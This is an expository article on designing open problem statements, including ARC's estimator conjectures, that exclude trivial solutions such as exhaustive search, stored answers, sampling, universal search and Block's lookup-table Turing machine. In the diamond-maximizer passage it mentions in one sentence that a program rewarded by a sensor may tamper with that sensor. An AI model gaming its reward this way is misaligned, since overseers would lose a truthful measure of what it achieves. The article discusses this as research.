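# Designing open problem statements that rule out trivial solutions

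## What counts as a trivial solution

An open problem is an unanswered question that someone has written down for others to work on. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, pose open problems as mathematical conjectures, scored benchmarks and sometimes prize contests. The poser usually wants more than the answer. For example, someone who asks for a way to predict how often a neural network will misbehave hopes to learn how the network works, and the written conditions are only a proxy for that goal.

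A trivial solution is an answer that meets the stated conditions without supplying the understanding the poser wanted. It can still be legitimate and correct. For example, trying all 10,000 settings of a four-digit combination lock will open it, but doesn't teach anyone how locks work. Computer scientists, cryptographers and benchmark designers have all had to word problems so that such answers fail. Some of the best-documented attempts come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research and has published discarded drafts of its problems along with its reasons for discarding them.

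### The parts of a problem statement

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), a standard textbook on hard computational problems, describes a problem by its parameters and the properties a solution must have. Giving each parameter a specific value produces an instance of the problem. An algorithm solves the problem only if it produces a solution for every instance, so a method that works only for four particular cities does not solve the problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

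The running example is a function f that takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The task is to predict its average output over all 2ⁿ possible inputs. If an output of 1 stands for "the AI system does something catastrophic on this input", the average is the probability of catastrophe on a random input. A careless problem statement, such as "Find a method that predicts the average output of a function on n-bit inputs", leaves almost everything unspecified.

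The problem statement leaves open which functions count as instances and what the solver can see of them. The solver might receive the full wiring of a circuit that computes the function, or might only be able to supply inputs and read outputs. The method might have to work for every function, or for most functions drawn at random from a stated distribution.

A problem statement can also admit a trivial solution if it puts "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Suppose it says that for every function there exists a program that prints its average. This is trivially true, because if the average is 0.42, the program "print 0.42" exists, even if nobody can identify it. The statement should instead say that there exists one program that prints the right average for every function. In *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson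 complains that he has met this confusion dozens of times. His example is the open question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). A fast program that answers this question correctly already exists, since it is either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no". Gary Drescher, a commenter on the post, explains that requiring a program to handle infinitely many instances solves the problem, because a finite program can store only finitely many answers and has to compute the rest.

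The resources are running time, memory, and sometimes advice. Advice is a string of bits given to an algorithm to help it, regardless of how the string was found. It often goes to a verifier, an algorithm that accepts or rejects a claim about an instance, such as "this circuit never outputs 1". The success condition specifies how close the answer must be and how to measure the distance. The baseline is the simple method that a solution must match or beat using the same resources.

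The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contains a draft with all of these parts. Cut down to the running example, it goes like this. There exists an estimator G such that, for every f, there exists a piece of advice no longer than a constant multiple of the description of f, such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G runs in at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times the time needed to run f once;
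- the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of f's output;
- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of f.

The odd-looking limits come from the baseline, sampling, which runs f on randomly chosen inputs and averages the outputs. The average of N independent samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so N = 1/ε² samples give exactly the time and error in the draft.

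### Five ways to meet a careless statement

The costs below are for a function that outputs 0 or 1.

| Trivial solution | Cost at n = 10 | Cost at n = 100 | Gap in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1,024 runs | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ runs | no time limit |
| Store the answer | 11 bits | 101 bits | one fixed function, or advice chosen after the function |
| Sample | 10,000 runs for a typical error of 0.005 or less | the same | a tolerance that sampling can reach |
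| Return a constant | no runs | no runs | a forgiving error measure, or instances that are all alike |
| Exploit an undefined word | depends on the reading | depends on the reading | a condition without a definition |

**Running every input** gives an exact answer and takes no noticeable time at n = 10, but at n = 100 a machine doing a billion runs a second would need about 40 trillion years. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes the same gap in a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by checking all 2ⁿ candidate strings, so the problem is interesting only if it asks for a method whose running time grows like a fixed power of n, which turns it into P versus NP.

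**Storing the answer** takes little space even when n is large. The average of a 0-or-1 function on 100-bit inputs is a whole number divided by 2¹⁰⁰, and that whole number fits in 101 bits. In ARC's draft, the advice is chosen after the function, so the advice can be the average, and G can copy it out. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a plain-language guide to the draft, gives the example "The expectation value of this model is 0.42". That sentence is short, quick to use and accurate, and the draft doesn't consider how the number was found, which may have taken a thousand years of computation or an oracle. ARC noticed this loophole and closed it by adding another input, drawn at random after the advice is fixed.

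**Sampling** is hard to rule out because the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with n. Telling an average of 0.49 from one of 0.50 takes about 10,000 runs for a function of any size. At n = 10, running all 1,024 inputs is better for precise work because it takes fewer runs. But sampling can't reliably detect rare events. If f outputs 1 on one input in 10¹⁸, a sampler needs about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single 1.

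**Returning a constant** can give a very low squared error. If a function outputs 1 on one input in a billion and 0 on the rest, estimating its average as 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling needs about a billion runs to do better. The constant 0.5 works well when every output of f is an independent coin flip. The true average then typically lies within about 0.016 of 0.5 at n = 10, and within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at n = 100. If a problem's instances are drawn this way, its answer is always 0.5 for practical purposes.

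Wu and Hilton (2024) faced this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ times, about 65,000, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero. They computed the true values from 2³² runs, about four billion. They replaced squared error with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰, but the new loss is about 206. They also used a trivial solution, the best possible constant estimate, as their baseline.

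This repair also had a fault, because the ratio is undefined when an estimate is exactly zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's outputs through a fitted curve before scoring them, but fitting the curve required the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. Their replacement loss gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty, and has a parameter that sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. With roughly even penalties, their new method often beat the strongest older one, but with heavy penalties for underestimates, the older method could score better because it tends to guess high. The choice of error measure therefore partly determines which method wins, and it seems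 better for whoever poses the problem to make that choice knowingly.

**Exploiting an undefined word** is the least mathematical of the five. The third condition in the draft from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that G be "mechanistic", a word ARC admits it has not formally defined. In ARC's illustration, a rough argument from structure puts the average at 0, and G then runs f on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would output 1. A mechanistic estimator should output 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known reason for the other inputs to resemble those hundred. That is about 0.1 at n = 10 and about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ at n = 100. ARC also gives the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says this is not entirely correct. A solver who treated the rule as the definition could run f on 10,000 evenly spaced inputs, average the results, and claim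 the method qualifies because it uses no randomness.

"Explain" is as vague as "mechanistic". In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a former ARC researcher worried about the plan to explain everything in a neural network except brute facts of its training data, such as "Obama" following "Barack". If "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation is complete but useless for safety. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation had since dropped the exemption for purely computational systems and now aims to explain everything in them. That makes the boundary between what must be explained and what is exempt clearer, though facts about outside data still need one.

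A problem statement can avoid relying on an undefined word by requiring solutions to beat a baseline. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Its instances are networks with random weights, its success condition is a mean squared error of order ε², and its baseline is sampling, which takes time of order n²/ε² for a network n neurons wide. The paper's method takes time of order n/ε² when ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Sampling could not have achieved this, so there is no need to argue about whether the method is secretly sampling. The set of instances is narrow, though, because the networks are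 untrained and the guarantee holds only for wide networks of fixed depth.

### Too easy, impossible, or uninformative

Each of the five solutions exposes a fault in the statement it satisfies, but statements can be faulty in different ways. A statement is too easy if a familiar method already meets it with little effort, as sampling meets any loose tolerance. It is impossible if nothing can meet it. A solvable statement is uninformative if meeting it teaches the poser nothing, even if that takes years of effort. The thousand-year computation of 0.42 is an example of this.

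The mathematician George Pólya taught students to look for something close to the first two. *How to Solve It* (Pólya, 1957) recommends asking, among other things, whether a problem's condition is insufficient, redundant or contradictory. The list doesn't include conditions that are sufficient and consistent but still miss the point, perhaps because a textbook exercise is meant to be solved, whereas an open problem in alignment is meant to produce a method.

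Any condition added to rule out a trivial solution may make the problem impossible, even if the condition looks reasonable. Suppose the poser rules out sampling by demanding the exact average of any circuit in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The exact average is zero only when no input makes the circuit output 1, and a fast way to decide that for every circuit would prove that P equals NP. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P does not equal NP. Or suppose the poser bans randomness and lets the solver see only inputs and outputs. After a billion runs at n = 100, all giving 0, the unseen inputs could still all give 1, so the average could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

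Changing a single number can turn a plausible conjecture into one that is probably false. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents a conjecture about circuits with a certain very unlikely property. A verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. ARC notes that with 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. Sometimes the poser can add one condition only by loosening another. ARC considered requiring that the estimator be able to check its advice, but concluded that the time limit would then have to be multiplied by the size of the network's description, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

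Uninformative solutions are harder to guard against, because no proof or score reveals them. ARC concedes that some verifier might satisfy its conjecture with advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure. If the answer does turn on something unsatisfying, ARC expects that this will probably make the conjecture true, not false.

### Trivial for whom?

Whether a solution is trivial can't be judged from the problem's wording alone. Garey and Johnson open their book with an employee whose boss wants a method for designing "bandersnatch" components. The employee can find nothing much better than searching through all possible designs. This search is correct, but it would take years for each set of specifications, and the department is already 13 components behind. The same method would be acceptable if the boss needed only one component and could wait a decade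 for it.

The same applies to the n-bit function. Exhaustive search is the right way to average one function over 10-bit inputs, since there are only 1,024 of them. But ARC wants a method that still works when f is a large neural network joined to a catastrophe detector, and when catastrophes are far too rare to sample. In ARC's example, the detector fires only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Exhaustive search and sampling are therefore both bad answers for ARC's purpose, even though they are correct on small cases.

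Whether a solution is trivial also depends on what kind of understanding the researcher wants. Most researchers who study the insides of neural networks want explanations that people can follow. ARC accepts explanations as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use them. A researcher who wants a readable explanation could fairly call such an answer trivial.

A method can also contain some brute force without being trivial. ARC describes a circuit on 100-bit inputs whose average output is 0.49, where a naive structural argument would give 0.50. Given advice that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator runs all 1,024 settings of those bits and gets the exact average, with about a tenth of the computation that sampling would need just to detect the discrepancy. Those runs are exhaustive search, but ARC counts them as part of a good answer because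 the knowledge of which bits matter came from the circuit's structure.

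## Time limits against exhaustive search

The usual defence against exhaustive search is a limit on running time. Trying every input of an n-bit function takes 2ⁿ runs, so each extra bit doubles the work. Suppose the problem statement allows n³ runs. Exhaustive search is possible at n = 9, where it needs 512 runs and the limit is 729, but not at n = 10, where it needs 1,024 and the limit is 1,000. At n = 100, the limit is a million runs, enough to try only a negligible share of the inputs. To solve the problem for large n, a solver has to find something about the function that makes most of the runs unnecessary.

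### Growth limits and concrete budgets

Jack Edmonds drew this line in 1965, as Recht recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026). Edmonds had a method for finding the largest set of links in a network in which no two links share a node. Listing every such set and picking the largest would also work, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the network. His method took on the order of n⁴ steps for n nodes, and he called it "good" for want of a better word. He wanted the bound to hold at every size because, on Recht's reading, he feared someone might rig the problem with a few unnaturally hard small cases. Later theorists took "good" to mean polynomial time. The Cobham-Edmonds thesis, the subject of Ladha, Luo and Tian's *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), identifies feasible computation with polynomial time.

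A polynomial time limit restricts how running time grows with instance size, but doesn't bound it at any particular size. Recht points out that a method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. Such a method is slower than a 2ⁿ search until n reaches about 13,700. A solver can also run exhaustive search on every instance below some fixed size, however large, and switch to a cleverer method above it without changing the growth rate.

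A concrete budget fixes the number of operations at a stated size, for example 10¹² operations at n = 100. This rules out exhaustive search, because there are about 10³⁰ inputs at that size. ARC's 2026 contest used a budget of this kind, counted in FLOPs. But the poser has to choose the sizes carefully. At n = 30 there are only about a billion inputs, so the same budget would be enough to run all of them if each run took fewer than about 900 operations. Meeting the budget at one size also doesn't show that a method works at larger sizes, and one tuned to n = 100 may fail at n = 1,000.

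Edmonds worried that a rigid criterion would hold back useful algorithms. He mentioned the simplex method for linear programming, and nobody then knew how its running time grew with problem size. Victor Klee and George Minty later built instances on which a standard version of it takes exponential time, yet it is fast on most problems that arise in practice. Requiring polynomial time on every instance would have ruled it out, so a poser who wants to admit such algorithms can instead set a concrete time budget on realistic instances.

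### Universal search

A growth limit has a stranger weakness, which follows from an algorithm that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The weakness affects problems whose answers are quick to check. In a variant of the running example, the task is to find an input on which f outputs 1. Finding one may be hard, but checking a candidate takes one run of f.

Levin's universal search doesn't try inputs. It tries programs:

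1. Treat every string of bits as a possible program, written in a language where no program is the beginning of another.
2. In round k, run each program of length ℓ (up to k bits) for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Shorter programs therefore get more time.
3. Whenever a program prints a candidate answer, check it, and count the check as part of that program's steps. Stop at the first correct answer.
4. If the round produces none, start round k + 1, which doubles every program's allowance.

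Suppose the best program for the problem is ℓ bits long and needs t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round k where its allowance of 2^(k−ℓ) steps is at least t, so 2^k is less than 2 × 2^ℓ × t. Because no program is the beginning of another, the allowances in round k add up to at most 2^k steps. All rounds through round k together take less than 2 × 2^k steps, so the total is below 4 × 2^ℓ × t, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs.

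The length ℓ doesn't depend on n, so if some program solves the problem in n³ steps, universal search solves it in a constant times n³ steps and meets the same growth limit. But if the best program is 1,000 bits (125 bytes) long, 2^ℓ is about 1.07 × 10³⁰¹. A job that takes the best program one second could take universal search more than 10³⁰¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

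A growth limit excludes enumeration of inputs, but enumeration of programs meets the limit whenever any solution does. If P equals NP, then enumeration of programs, which anyone can already write down, is a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a solution to every solvable NP problem. Writing it down would not explain why P equals NP.

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers. If f never outputs 1, the search runs forever. It also can't find the average of f, because nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a proposed value, such as 0.42, is right. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Marcus Hutter avoided the need for a quick check by searching through proofs. His algorithm looks for programs that provably compute the required function, along with provable bounds on their running time, and runs the most promising one. Its running time is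 at most about five times that of the best such program, plus additional time that includes an astronomically large constant for finding the proof.

A concrete time limit excludes both algorithms. Requiring a proof of the running time also helps, though less directly, because a solver who submits universal search would have to prove that a fast program exists, and the usual way to prove that is to give one.

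### Problems posed without a limit

Some people who pose problems deliberately allow unlimited computation instead of setting a time limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends this in *Methodology of unbounded analysis*. Nate Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, argues for it with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, and his objection did not rest on a shortage of computing power. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly, by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. He put the number of lines at around 10¹²⁰, so no computer could carry this out. But his method settled what a chess program is supposed to compute, and later researchers could work on approximating it with less computation.

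Yudkowsky's diamond-maximizer problem applies the policy to AI. The task is to specify a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is simple so that nobody has to describe human values first.

Unlimited search does not solve the problem. The program could consider every possible plan, but to score each one it must predict how much diamond the plan would produce, using a model of the world that it learned from observation. If the model describes the world in terms of quantum fields, no part of it is labeled "carbon atom". The programmer could instead reward the program whenever a sensor detects diamond, but then the highest-scoring plan may be to tamper with the sensor. The poser removed the time limit to find difficulties like these, which remain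 however long the program can search.

A solution by enumeration can even be welcome. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) asks how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. MIRI researchers had listed this as an open problem. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. It requires that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

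The paper's algorithm meets this requirement by listing all such traders. On day n it takes the first n of them, limits what each can lose, and gives less weight to those further down the list. It adds up their trades and searches possible prices until it finds some at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing, however the undecided statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Enumerating both traders and prices makes the algorithm far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long the probabilities take to become good.

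MIRI's researchers accepted this because the requirement was the main result. From it alone, they proved that the probabilities converge, become logically consistent in the limit, and reflect patterns before the proofs are found. The algorithm's purpose was to show that the requirement can be met. The definition limits how fast the traders' running time can grow, but sets no time limit on the reasoner.

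Allowing unlimited computation makes the most sense when nobody knows what a correct program would compute, because under a time limit solvers could spend years on efficient versions of the wrong thing. A limit is most useful when exhaustive search already gives the right answer. Without a limit, for example, solvers can find the average of f by running it on all 2ⁿ inputs, and the problem is only interesting if they have to find another way.

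Unlimited computation can also hide a difficulty. A reasoner that could instantly check every mathematical statement would not need probabilities for them, so *Logical Induction* had to make its reasoner answer before the proofs were available. A sensible first step is probably to try writing the exhaustive program. If that succeeds, the poser should add a time limit. Otherwise, the problem doesn't need one yet.

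### Proofs shorter than exhaustive search

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a version of the first policy on small neural networks. They measured understanding of a network by the length of a proof that the network was accurate. Their networks output the largest of a few numbers. The main case used four numbers, each from a set of 64.

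The baseline was an exhaustive proof that ran the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counted the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to rely on how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can check a few numbers at a time and combine the results. One family of proofs needed work on the order of 64³, about 262,000, and gave bounds close to the true accuracy. Even shorter proofs gave weaker bounds.

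"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 102 proof strategies tested on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and at a given length, a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound. Someone posing a problem could therefore score an explanation by both the length of its proof and the accuracy the proof guarantees. Exhaustive search would get the best possible score for its bound and the worst for its length, so the problem statement wouldn't have to ban it.

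The difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network's weights that have no apparent structure. A short proof can't check each one, so it must use a worst-case bound on their combined effect. The errors then compound and weaken the guarantee, probably more severely in larger networks. ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this by giving up the guarantee and treating unexplained errors as independent unless there is reason to think otherwise.

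Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took the method further in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They studied networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, for which earlier researchers had published competing explanations. Their explanation gave a proof that ran about three times faster than exhaustive search and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on one group. They couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The speedup was small, but it was enough to tell the explanations apart.

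### When "exponential time" is an assumption

Problem posers often justify a time limit by saying that any method without real insight would take exponential time. Simple counting shows that exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ runs, but the claim that every other method, known or unknown, is also slow is usually unproved. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field has no tools for proving strong lower bounds without assumptions. He thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove the main assumptions in the near future, but AI systems disproved several of them in October 2026.

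The best-known example concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has the form "this one is true, or that one is false, or that other one is true". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. By August 2026 the record, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, was about 1.307ⁿ, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

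OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. Anthropic announced its own refutation in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm with no human input. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

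In early October, before the refutations of ETH, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about problems that are already fairly easy. 3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and the assumptions said that nobody could lower either exponent. An Anthropic model discovered the algorithm that lowers both, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it.

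| Problem | What the assumption ruled out | New running time | Possible weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | exponents that grow more slowly than n | 2^(constant × n·log log n/√(log n)) | for some c between 0 and 1, nothing as fast as 2^(n^c) |
| 3SUM | any exponent below 2 | n^1.9992 | no exponent below 1.5 |
| APSP | any exponent below 3 | n^2.9995 | no exponent below 2.5 |

The last column comes from Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the old assumptions. He relied on his own opinion and on the fact that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. For P versus NP, he found it more compelling that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he knew of no comparable theorem for the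 other three. He has little confidence in the replacements, and expects the one for 3SUM to last only until an AI finds an n^1.499999 algorithm.

Proofs that exhaustive search is unavoidable tend to fail because they assume too much about what an algorithm can do. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, made this objection to a published paper that claimed to prove SAT needs exponential time. Valid lower bounds have a related limitation when they cover only restricted kinds of algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a proof that 3SUM needs on the order of n² steps if the algorithm can only compare simple sums of the inputs. Their own method doesn't obey that restriction, because it uses hashing to remove the numbers and then counts triangles in a network with the help of matrix multiplication.

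Researchers had shown that 3SUM and APSP can both be translated into a certain triangle problem, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the area. But a translation also works as an algorithm, so when a fast method for a suitable version of the triangle problem appeared, it led to faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and a long list of related problems. Someone who writes "a solution to this would also give a faster algorithm for 3SUM" in a problem statement may mean it as a warning that the problem is hard, but solvers can also use it as a way to attack 3SUM.

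The new algorithms change almost nothing in practice. Lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% on a billion numbers, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, even in the version with the best bound, is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical SAT solvers use.

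The problem page from August shows the weakness of growth limits. It called for a 3-SAT algorithm with running time O(cⁿ) for some c below 1.3069. OpenAI's algorithm meets that requirement because its running time eventually falls below cⁿ for every c above 1. This is a major discovery for someone who posed the question to learn about the limits of computation, but someone who wanted to solve real instances faster got exhaustive search. Adding "and solve these 500-variable instances within a day" would have separated the two goals.

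The refutations matter more for what a poser can infer from a time limit. A poser who relied only on one of the refuted assumptions to conclude that a limit forces insight now needs another argument, though the conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow points out. He also notes that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not help with problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

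OpenAI's algorithm also counts the satisfying settings. In the running example, dividing that count by 2ⁿ gives the exact average of f, so computing that average no longer takes exponential time if f is written as a 3-SAT formula. Rewriting a general circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds roughly one variable per gate. The new bound still beats 2ⁿ for a circuit with a few gates per input bit, once n is large enough, but it doesn't help with a neural network that performs millions of operations on each input.

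P versus NP remains open, so the case against demanding exact averages of arbitrary circuits in polynomial time is as strong as before. Time limits set relative to a known baseline are also unaffected, since they don't depend on any claim about what is impossible. The same is true of a limit that allows only enough time to read the input, such as the linear-time limit in ARC's triangle-counting problem. If the solver can only supply inputs and read outputs, finding a single hidden 1 among 2ⁿ inputs provably takes exponentially many queries, whatever the algorithm.

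## Size limits against lookup tables

A time limit covers only the work a solver does after the input arrives. Suppose the task is to output f(x) for a given n-bit input x, where f is a fixed function. A solver could compute f on every possible input beforehand, store the results in a table, and then look up the answer. This lookup table is the extreme case of precomputation, which means doing work before the input is known and storing the results. A lookup takes roughly n steps, so even a strict time limit allows it.

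The weakness of a lookup table is its size. For a function that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, the table takes 2ⁿ bits, which is 128 bytes at n = 10, about 134 megabytes at n = 30, and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ bits at n = 100. A table of conversations is larger still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible conversations of 100 tokens. A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the other person might say. If the other person writes half the tokens, this table still needs about 10²³⁵ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

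A poser can therefore exclude tables by limiting a solution's description length, the number of bits needed to write down the program and its data. The limit doesn't exclude a stored average, which is already short. It also only makes sense if f has a description much shorter than its table, and most functions don't. If the table has N bits, there are 2^N possible functions but fewer than 2^(N−20) descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one function in a million has such a description. A poser who draws functions uniformly at random and asks for a short program for each one has set an impossible problem.

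### A table that passes the Turing test

The best-known argument about lookup tables comes from philosophy. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people defined intelligence as the ability to pass this test. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) considers a more generous version of that definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. It then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in Block's view, no intelligence.

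Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out how a particular person would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that match everything typed so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers supplied all the intelligence in its replies. Two systems can therefore behave identically while only one is intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on what happens inside a system.

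Block considers the objection that the machine would be too large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's test uses 100 of them, the machine has to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Block replies that its size doesn't matter, because a proposed definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed Block to consider an amended definition, on which the replies count as intelligent only if the machine avoids exponential growth in the resources it uses. This is effectively a size limit. Block answers that adopting the amendment concedes the argument, since it adds a condition on the machine's insides, and that it may exclude people too, if human brains only postpone exponential growth for long enough to get by. Block also thinks that someone who adds a condition to exclude one counterexample should expect another, and offers a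 computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. This computer needs no giant table, and a longer conversation only means solving the same equations for longer. Block considers it at least arguable that this machine is not intelligent either.

### Shieber's bound on physical size

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues, on statistical and physical grounds, that a short conversation would expose any such machine that could physically exist.

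The statistical half of the argument generalizes from a sample of conversations to all of them. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles three-quarters of a random sample is at most about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the conversations that nobody tried, and if it works by memory alone, it must have stored them.

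The physical half of the argument limits how much a lookup table can store. Shieber assumes that every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres wide in the universe holds one bit, since this is the smallest scale at which physics allows storage. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per character, so about 670 characters, or 140 words, allow more than 10²⁰⁰ different conversations. Speaking 140 words at normal speed takes less than a minute. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the test would need only about 800 words.

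Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds that the machine must fetch its reply before the judge notices a delay. A larger store holds more conversations, but signals take longer to cross it. This delay limit cuts the longest test a table could pass from about 37 seconds to 27, and the result no longer depends on the size of the universe. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, could only pass tests shorter than six seconds.

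This doesn't answer Block's point about definitions, and Shieber concedes that no purely logical argument rules the table out. It is more useful to someone writing a problem statement, because solvers have to submit something that exists. Block's complaint that a size limit requires looking inside the machine also loses its force, since a problem statement can say how large a program may be.

The statistical half, however, relies on the weak assumption that the judge's questions are a fair sample of all possible ones. Real conversations often begin in the same few ways, so a small table of common exchanges could do well against an unimaginative judge. Shieber makes a related point about rigged demonstrations, in which the questioner stays on topics that the machine can handle.

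The bound also excludes only complete tables. Block suggests that a small table combined with stock tricks, such as turning the judge's statements back into questions, might do as well as a bored human. Shieber's bound doesn't rule out this machine or the particle simulator, and Shieber says other arguments against the Turing test might still work. A limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits is far too loose to force a solver to discover anything. A poser who wants to exclude more than complete tables has to choose a much smaller limit.

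### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

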